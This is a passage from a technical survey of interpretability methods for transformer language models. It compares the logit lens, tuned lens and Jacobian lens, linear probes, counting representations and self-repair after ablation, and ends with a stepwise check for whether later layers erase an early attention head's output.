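The lens can also be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of the larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. A change in the lens's top token from one layer to the next may therefore reflect this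 bias shrinking rather than new evidence from the text.

Belrose and colleagues trace part of the bias to skipping the later layers, which treats their contributions as zero. Suppose the toy model's later layers add (0, 0, −5) for every text. An earlier readout omits this constant, so it overstates the first token's advantage by 5 logits. The earlier layer's coordinates then differ from the final layer's in origin as well as direction.

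Evidence also suggests that the directions themselves drift. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared layers by their covariance matrices, which describe how the entries of the stream vary together. After they removed two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. New content could also change the covariances. But a linear correction trained for one layer also worked at nearby layers, and it lost more accuracy where the covariances were less similar (rank correlation −0.78), as one would expect if the coordinates change gradually with depth.

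### What newer models show

The same problem appears in models released since then. Curth and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on family stories that end with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In every model, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two thirds of the way through the network. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. The lens gave family words no probability in the earlier layers of the Phi and Qwen2.5 models.

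*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used the logit lens to look for traits trained into versions of a 16-layer OLMo model. At layer 7, the probability of words related to the trait rose above the noise level in only one case, where it was about a tenth of its value at layers 14 and 15. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to explain another model's activations, performed well at layer 7. Much of the relevant information was therefore probably present at that layer, although the logit lens showed little or none of it.

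Correcting for the change of coordinates helps, but not enough to reveal what early heads do. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, considered the logit lens too unreliable for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, so they used the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens ranked one of the ten most common tokens first in more than 75% of cases, compared with 33% in the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions later changed.

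Gupta and colleagues call these choices statistical guesses by the model, but they may instead come from the lens. The lens is trained to match the final prediction, so when a state contains little that helps, it does best by favouring common tokens. Either way, the result fits what is known about early heads. Knowing that the preceding token was "he" may not help much in predicting the next token until later layers have used that information to recognize a word.

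*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar limit for models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It introduces a lens based on an intermediate state's average effect on later outputs. This lens gives meaningful results at depths where the logit lens does not, but it too gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. A vector that directs attention to different content in each text may have almost no average effect on any particular token.

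The gap between what a probe can read and what the output matrix can read also appears outside language models. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For simple arithmetic relationships, a linear probe could read the answer by layer 5, several layers before the model put it into the form its output stage uses.

### Counts that probes can read and the output matrix cannot

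Counting provides the most detailed evidence about orthogonality. A model can use a count that isn't a candidate for the next token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how attention heads in a language model's first two layers track the number of characters in a line. Different heads specialize in different ranges of positions, and their outputs sum to a representation of the count. The paper found this representation with probes, not by decoding it into tokens.

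In other tasks the count is the answer, and models still get it wrong. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave Qwen3-8B passages that varied in length, spacing and number of distracting animals, and asked questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Linear probes on the stream, averaged over the tokens that named the animals, predicted the count almost perfectly ($R^2$ was 0.977 at the first layer and above 0.99 through most of the network). When Garcia applied the logit lens to the same averaged states, the correct number ranked first among the number tokens in at most 23.4% of cases. At the last token of the prompt, this figure peaked at 41.6%.

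Garcia then compared the probes' directions with the unembedding vectors of the number tokens. The average absolute cosine was 0.016, and it did not exceed 0.032 at any layer. Random directions gave 0.013. A probe for the token the model was about to predict reached 0.115, so high dimensionality does not force the cosine to be this low. Garcia concludes that Qwen3-8B represents the count correctly but in a direction its output matrix does not read.

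Garcia tested part of this conclusion by retraining only the nine rows of the output matrix for the digits 1 to 9. When the model had to choose among those digits, accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. The final state therefore contained the information, and changing the readout recovered much of it. In free generation, the retrained model still scored 0% because it began its answers with other tokens. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, reports the same kind of misalignment, and a small correction to the output matrix improved single-digit counting by up to 80% across six models.

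The low cosine is weaker evidence than it appears, because the direction a probe uses to read a count can differ from the direction in which the count moves the stream. Suppose the output direction is (0, 0, 1), a count of $k$ adds $k\,(1, 0, 1)$ to the stream, and unrelated content adds random amounts to the third entry. The best probe ignores the third entry and has weights (1, 0, 0), at right angles to the output direction, even though each extra item raises the logit by 1.

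Garcia partly addresses this by using other kinds of probes in the last five layers. The difference between average states gave a cosine of 0.038, and the main direction of variation gave 0.040. Garcia describes these values as near random, but they are about three times the random average. They are still well below the 0.115 for the predicted token, so the count seems poorly aligned with the output, though perhaps not completely orthogonal to it.

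Poor alignment also does not explain why the model answers wrongly. Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of more natural counting prompts correctly, even though the cosine was just as low, at 0.015. For those correct answers, later computation must have converted the count into a form that the output matrix could read. Poor alignment can explain why the logit lens misses a count at an intermediate layer, but something else must determine whether the conversion succeeds.

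A count can also be readable without the model using it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that the count was readable at every depth in six open-weight models, but changing the last token's state along the count direction almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at all the listed items did change the answer, though only in the middle layers. The readable copy at the last token was apparently unused, and the copy that affected the answer was spread over other positions. A logit lens applied to the last token would miss that second copy even if the copy's directions matched the output matrix perfectly.

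### Rival explanations of the counting errors

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) attributes a counting error to a late MLP. Asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B always answered "8". A probe could read the count from the first layer onwards, but the logit lens showed no number until 81% of the way through the network. At layer 14 of 16, the MLP changed the top-ranked number from 12 to 8. Larger Llama and small Qwen2.5 models that failed the task showed similar late changes, at 85–93% of their depth. Switching off the responsible MLP changed the wrong answer.

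Venkatesh describes the MLP as overwriting the correct count, but the results do not show this. The top digit before the change was 12, which was also wrong, and the probe could still read the count afterwards. It would be more accurate to say the MLP added support for a wrong answer and left the count in place, which would not be cancellation.

The probe may also have measured the last token's position rather than the count. Venkatesh trained it on only 13 prompts, each containing between 3 and 15 copies of a word. More copies make a longer prompt, so a probe that detected only position would appear to read the count. Garcia's passages guard against this better because their length varies independently of the count.

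Bai and Mehrotra offer a third explanation in *Count Me If You Can*, based on two models with around 30 billion parameters. The count remained readable when the models answered wrongly, but the average states for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. So the output matrix may point in a suitable direction but still fail to separate 14 from 15.

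Crowding would also explain some of Garcia's results. With the nine retrained rows, accuracy was 92% for a count of 1 and 100% for 2, but fell to 31% for 7. Garcia attributes the decline to competition from spaces, punctuation and other tokens, but these figures come from a forced choice among nine digits, which excludes those tokens. Accuracy also recovered to 72% for 9. That pattern is typical of values arranged along a line, since the last value has only one neighbour.

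### The question that direct readout answers well

These failures matter when researchers use the lens to find out what information a layer contains. The lens is more reliable for measuring how close the stream is to an answer. Curth and colleagues chose it over the tuned lens because they wanted to know when the answer becomes directly readable, and a trained correction would partly predict what later layers do. In the toy model, the early readout of 0 is correct as a measure of closeness to an answer, because the model would have no preference if it stopped there.

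The lens also needs no training data, so it cannot learn a shortcut such as prompt length. Its results correlate with whether the model answers correctly. On Garcia's counting prompts, the correct number ranked first among the number tokens in an average of 15.5 of 36 layers when the model's answer was right and 2.4 when it was wrong.

Before interpreting individual answers, Curth and colleagues checked that the lens gave substantial probability to the 14 possible family words. This check excludes layers where the top token is merely the best of a meaningless list. They found that in several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for stories with short chains of relationships than for those with long ones.

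A model can be close to an answer at one layer and still not give it. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens reached up to 50% accuracy on the longest chains at intermediate layers, but accuracy at the final layer was only 10%, often because the model printed a blank line instead of the answer. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained on.

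Their patching experiments reveal computation that the logit lens misses. Longer chains generally led the models to start combining information across tokens at earlier layers, even though in the larger models the answers to these stories became readable at later layers. Someone using only the logit lens on those larger models would think that work on the harder problems started later, when it had generally started earlier.

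## Other readouts and interventions, and what each can miss

Researchers have tried to get around the failures of direct readout in two ways. Some fit a separate map for each layer and apply it before the output matrix, which can correct for a change of coordinates. Others change the activations and measure how the output changes, which can reveal a vector's effect whatever direction it points in.

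### The tuned lens

The logit lens treats everything that the later layers add as zero. Belrose and colleagues replaced this zero with a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, and added a learned matrix $A_\ell$ that translates the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}_\ell(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

They left the model unchanged and trained each map to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones. The matrix started as the identity, so the lens was initially close to the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The trained lens was much less biased than the logit lens and gave sensible predictions in layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B where the logit lens had failed. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

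The tuned lens's map is trained to match the model's final output, which favors discarding content that later layers remove. If an early layer writes a vector and a later one subtracts it unused, the vector doesn't help predict that output, and giving it any weight only adds noise. This would be an improvement for L0H2, since the tuned lens could learn to ignore most of a vector that direct readout wrongly credits with an effect. But discarding such content makes the tuned lens less useful for finding out what an early layer has computed.

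The tuned lens can still recover content that the model uses before removing it. In the toy model, a head writes (2, 0, 0) and an MLP adds (−2, 0, 4). The first entry of the early state predicts the third entry of the final one, so the lens can learn to read 4 logits from the head's vector. It would learn the same weight if the first entry only appeared alongside whatever produced the answer. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by finding the directions that most affect the lens and removing them from the model's states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too. This supports the claim that the directions the lens depends on matter to the model, but it doesn't show that the directions the lens ignores are unimportant.

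The tuned lens retains more than its training target requires. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere, and recorded the lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear classifier using the scores from all layers identified the object's colour with 62% accuracy, compared with 85% from the full state at the best layer and 14% from the two final scores. Chance was 12%. Because the classifier combined layers, the result does not mean that the top tokens at any one layer would reveal the colour.

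### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses derivatives instead of training a map to match the output. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the stream at one position changes the final stream at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

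$$M_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens multiplies the intermediate state by $M_\ell$ and then applies the final normalization and unembedding. If $M_\ell$ were the identity, this would be the logit lens. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which studies Mamba models, uses a slightly different version that sums the derivatives over later positions instead of averaging them.

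To see what cancellation does to this readout, consider the layers one at a time. If $J_k$ is the Jacobian of what layer $k$ writes, a small change $\Delta$ in its input leaves the layer as $(I + J_k)\Delta$. The derivative across several layers is therefore a product:

$$\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_\ell} = (I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})$$

To include attention between positions, $x$ can stand for the streams at all positions joined into one long vector.

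If one layer responds to a direction $e$ by writing exactly $-e$, then $J_k e = -e$, so $(I + J_k)e = 0$ and nothing of $e$ reaches the layers above. If this happens in every context, the lens reads $e$ as zero. This condition is stricter than an eigenvalue of −1 in the symmetrized Jacobian that Patrawala and colleagues studied, because the layer must also write nothing in other directions.

It would be natural to conclude that the J-lens misses anything a layer removes, even if the model used it first. But using a direction adds a term of its own. Suppose layer 1 reads $e$ and writes $w$ in response, and layer 2 then removes $e$. The change becomes

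$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1)e = (I+J_2)(e+w) = (I+J_2)w$$

The lens can therefore read $e$ through its consequence $w$, even though $e$ itself is gone. In the toy model, it reads 4 logits from the head's vector, as the tuned lens does. The reading is zero only if later layers also remove $w$ or the effects disappear from the average for some other reason.

A vector's average effect can be zero even if no layer cancels it, because the same vector can have opposite effects in different texts. For example, it might raise a word's score by 4 in half of the texts and lower it by 4 in the other half.

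Derivatives can also be small where the actual effect is large. In the earlier induction example, a score of 8 gave one position about 99.7% of the attention when the other eight positions scored zero. The derivative of the attention weight with respect to the score is 0.0027 there. At that slope, lowering the score to zero would reduce the weight by only 2 percentage points, but the weight actually falls to 11%. A lens based on derivatives would miss nearly all of that change.

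Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they held attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives, so effects through queries and keys seem to contribute little to what the J-lens shows. This is a serious gap for early heads such as previous-token heads, which affect the output mainly by changing where later heads attend.

The table compares the methods on four versions of the toy model. In all four, the MLP completely cancels the head's vector. The readings are in logits and include only that vector's contribution. The head writes its vector in half of the texts, independently of everything else. Except in the third row, the MLP's response is proportional to what the head writes.

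| Head writes | MLP adds | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens | Logits lost without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 4) or (−2, 0, −4), depending on the text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 or −4 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 4), but only if the first entry exceeds 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, small changes to an entry of 0 or 2 do not cross the MLP's threshold, so the derivative is zero and the J-lens treats the MLP as inactive. The tuned lens finds the effect because it compares texts in which the head writes with texts in which it does not.

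### How far the J-lens reaches into early layers

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical explanation for the J-lens's noisy readings in early layers. Let $f$ be the function from a state $h$ at an intermediate layer to the average of the present and future final states. They show that if $h$ has a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

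The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of the final states from $h$, so for Gaussian states, averaging derivatives gives the same matrix as fitting a regression. The states in the third row of the table are not Gaussian, because the first entry is always 0 or 2 and never near the threshold.

In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the best linear map's error grows with distance from the final layer, as does the gap between that map and the average derivative. They conclude that these errors cause the J-lens to fail in early layers. That is plausible, but even the best linear map could give meaningless words there if the remaining layers use the same vector differently in each text.

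Yan and colleagues also found that the derivatives are largest in early layers, and that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of their squared size. Building the lens from only the top 10–20% of positions made it better at finding intermediate concepts. The large early derivatives are only weak evidence that later layers do not suppress most early changes. A few strongly amplified directions could dominate the total, and a change of a given size is proportionally larger in early layers, where the residual stream has a smaller norm.

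A variant called the R-Lens limits how much error accumulates as the derivatives pass back through the layers. Its developers report cleaner readings in earlier layers, but *U-Space* (2026) found no such improvement when it used the R-Lens to study uncertainty in language models.

Experiments with Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, show that whether a readout succeeds in early layers depends on the kind of word. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", *MicroLens* found the state among the J-lens's top five words at the city's token from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens did not show it until layer 22. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country's name first or second from layer 1 onwards.

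The J-lens did much worse with words in antonym and translation prompts. At layer 4, it ranked such a word about 200th at the word's own token. Swapping the word for another along the J-lens directions produced the new word's answer in at most 1% of cases. Copying the whole state from a prompt containing the new word produced it in 80–88% of cases, so the state did contain the information. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower, which fits the J-lens's averaging over contexts, since a word with many senses has less consistent effects across them.

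### A failed replication on GPT-2

In an informal replication on GPT-2 Small and Medium, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The main test used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model eventually ranked first. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was never worse than 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers. In GPT-2 Medium, the J-lens did better at only one of 23 layers, where the median ranks were 220 and 221, too close to matter.

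The first lens fit used 30 sequences, compared with the original 1,000 prompts, but refitting on 150 changed little. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the fit improved the J-lens's average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though it still lost the comparison at every layer. Leaving them out may have helped because GPT-2's early positions contain extreme activations that distort the average.

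The main test measures how close a state is to the next token, which favours the logit lens because the J-lens also averages over effects on later positions. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the following five tokens, a task closer to its purpose. GPT-2 is unusual because the logit lens already works reasonably well there. The replication is therefore evidence against treating the J-lens as a general improvement, but it does not contradict the results in models where the logit lens fails.

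### Probes and partial removal

A linear probe can find content that points away from every output token. It can also keep finding content after later layers have removed most of it. Suppose a head writes +5 or −5 along a direction, depending on whether the input has some property, and other content adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a later layer removes 90% of the head's vector, the remaining values are +0.5 and −0.5, each five standard deviations from zero. The projection ratio has fallen to 0.1, but the probe still makes almost no errors. High probe accuracy at every layer therefore doesn't rule out strong cancellation.

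Low accuracy is no better as a measure of removal, since re-encoding could also explain it, as with token erasure.

Fedzechkina and colleagues found that much of the information a probe can read remains in the output. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the object's colour could be read from the 30 to 40 highest final logits with 84% accuracy, nearly the same as from the best layer. Properties the question had not mentioned were also readable above chance, so later layers evidently do not delete everything the answer does not need. As Fedzechkina and colleagues stress, the result shows that the information is available, but not that the model used it.

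*MicroLens* uses an intervention to distinguish information the model uses from information that is only readable. In the Dallas question, "Texas" becomes readable at the city's token and later at the last token. Replacing "Texas" with another state at the city's token made the model answer with that state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same edit at the last token worked in at most 8%. *MicroLens* concludes that the model uses only the copy at the city's token.

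The edit at the last token may also have failed because of its direction. Near the top of the network, a word's J-lens direction approaches its output direction, so the edit may make the model say the name of the U.S. state. On the Dallas question, the model did answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". A failed edit along one direction is weaker evidence than a failed replacement of the whole hidden state, and replacing the whole hidden state at the last token did change the answer when done at layer 25 or later.

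### Splitting the output or the computation into parts

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, divides a token's final probability among the layers. If $p_\ell$ is the token's probability when the final normalization and unembedding act on layer $\ell$, each layer receives

$$p_\ell - p_{\ell-1}$$

These differences add up exactly to the total change in probability from a chosen baseline. A negative value means the token is less readable after that layer. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, layer 14 lowered the probability of "capital" by 0.081 and layer 15 raised it by 0.080.

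The method's default version adds no information to the logit lens, because each term is the difference between two logit-lens readings. A negative value does not prove cancellation, since a token's probability also falls when a competing token's score rises. Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores effects that pass through later blocks, which account for most of what early heads do. The paper proposes ablation tests but reports none.

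Cross-layer transcoders represent the computation itself. They replace a model's MLPs with a large set of features, each of which reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a_k$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat m^\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell} D_{k\to\ell}\,a_k$$

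where $D_{k\to\ell}$ holds the vectors that those features write at layer $\ell$. A single feature could write (2, 0, 0) at layer 5 and (−2, 0, 4) at layer 6, so the dictionary can show a write and its later removal together, which a single-layer SAE cannot do.

This representation does not establish what caused the removal. It attributes the second write to the early feature, but in the original model the layer 6 MLP might instead be responding to something that usually accompanies that feature. Deleting the first write from that MLP's input would distinguish these possibilities. A transcoder also replaces only MLPs, so it would not explain a case like L0H2, in which attention heads both write and erase.

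### Self-repair after an ablation

Ablation can detect early components that every readout misses, but later components may behave differently once an earlier one is removed. Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy "Mary" in the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, and later heads took over some of the copying.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the same phenomenon the Hydra effect. They removed whole layers while the model processed CounterFact, a set of factual statements, and found no clear correlation between a layer's direct effect and the change in the output when it was removed. They also identified late MLPs that partly negate what earlier components add. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text.

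They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. Self-repair is the difference between this change and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits and replacing its output costs only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

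Rushing and Nanda tested models on a million tokens from the Pile and found self-repair for many heads in Pythia-1B. They also found it in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, especially in later layers. Self-repair was usually incomplete, so replacing a head still made the model slightly worse on average. It also varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later response exceeded the head's original effect, and the model did better without the head.

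Part of the repair comes from normalization and needs no response from any later head or MLP. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final normalization scales before and after the ablation, and no later component changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream usually shortens the stream. The final LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which increases the remaining contributions to the logit. If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 1, and the ratio of the stream's old length to its new length is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.72 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output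 with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

They estimate the share due to normalization at about 30%, but describe it both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect. The calculation supports the second description. For example, if normalization offsets 30% of a direct effect and the total repair offsets 60%, normalization accounts for half of the repair. They also limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, so the figure is only a rough guide.

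### Compensation and cancellation can look the same

Suppose a head contributes 1 logit. In one model, a later component cancels 0.7 of it in every ordinary run. In another, a later component contributes 0.7 logits only when the head is missing.

| | Later component, normal run | Later component, head removed | Total, normal run | Total, head removed | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
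| Compensation | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both ablations cause a 0.3-logit drop and give the same self-repair score. Only the later component's contribution in the normal run distinguishes the two cases. In the first case, which L0H2 resembles, DLA exaggerates the head's net effect. In the second, DLA correctly measures the head's contribution to the normal run, and ablation understates it.

Copy suppression can produce the same pattern. A copy-suppression head lowers the score of a word that earlier components favour and that has already appeared in the text. If an ablation removes the component that favoured the word, the later head has less to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks. McDougall and colleagues identified this mechanism in 2023, and it explains part of the backup behaviour in the Mary and John circuit.

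Rushing and Nanda found a similar pattern, which they call anti-erasure, in individual MLP neurons. After replacing the output of head L10H11 in Pythia-160M, they examined the final-MLP neuron that offset the loss most on each token. This neuron usually opposed the correct answer in the normal run, and it did so less after the replacement. In Llama-7B, the top neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined.

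Selection explains some of this pattern. Even if neurons' contributions changed at random, the one with the largest increase would tend to start from a negative value. Comparing the results with those for the same number of neurons after replacing an unrelated vector would show how much of the effect remains. Rushing and Nanda note that many other neurons change slightly in both directions, and that the responsible neurons vary between texts. No neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined for this.

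There is also evidence for the second kind of compensation. In the Mary and John circuit, the backup heads start copying names if they receive the stream that the earlier name-copying heads normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream signals an unfinished task, which the first suitable head completes and marks as done. Removing that head would leave the signal in place for the next one. The backup heads did not necessarily develop as backups, since they also copy names during normal runs on other text.

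### What self-repair means for early heads

The self-repair score is hard to interpret for early heads because their direct effects are often close to zero. In the toy model, the head's direct effect is 0 but removing it lowers the output by 4 logits, so its score is −4. Rushing and Nanda call negative scores downstream breakage when the head's direct effect was positive, and they set such cases aside, but breakage is expected for a head that works through composition.

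Their measurements therefore do not show how well a model compensates for lost early information. They mention informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. That fits Xu's finding that removing groups of previous-token heads greatly reduced accuracy. Removing just one of these heads had a small effect, but this need not be self-repair either, since the remaining heads with the same function can be enough without changing what they do.

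Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping the model closer to its usual states by avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalization scale fixed, or using path patching.

### An ordered check for one early head

The steps below test whether later layers remove an early head's output and whether the model uses that output before they do. Each step should cover many texts and report the spread as well as the median.

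1. Compute the projection ratio of the stream onto the head's output just before the head writes and after every later block. If the ratio rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, later layers have left the vector in the sum. A falling cosine with the stream would then indicate dilution. If the ratio falls towards 0, something has cancelled the vector, and the next two steps look for the cause.

2. Project every later component's output onto the head's output. Components with consistently negative ratios are the candidates, and their ratios should account for the fall in the stream's ratio. Repeating the calculation with the head's output from another text shows how much of the opposition comes from vectors that are the same everywhere. If no single component stands out, many small contributions may be responsible.

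3. Subtract the head's output from the input of the candidates alone and measure their ratios again. If the opposition disappears, they were responding to the head's output, which supports erasure. If it remains, they are cancelling the vector for some other reason, perhaps in response to older content that the head also read. Subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length provides a control. If the candidates oppose that vector just as strongly when it is present in their input, they probably shrink most of what they read, and their response is not specific to this head.

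4. Replace the head's input with the input from unrelated texts of the same length. If its output and DLA barely change, as with L0H2, a high DLA score for one answer does not show that the head recognized anything relevant. The model's predictions need checking too. If the output does change with the text, compare pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, such as the preceding token, to find out what it depends on.

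5. Use path patching to find which later components read the head's output, testing queries, keys, values and MLPs separately. An effect through queries or keys means that the head steers attention, whatever a readout shows. Patch groups of readers together as well, since several may share the work. Readers located before the removal support the view that the model uses the vector and then erases it. If only the erasing components respond, and patching the other paths together changes nothing, the model probably removes the vector without having used it for the task tested.
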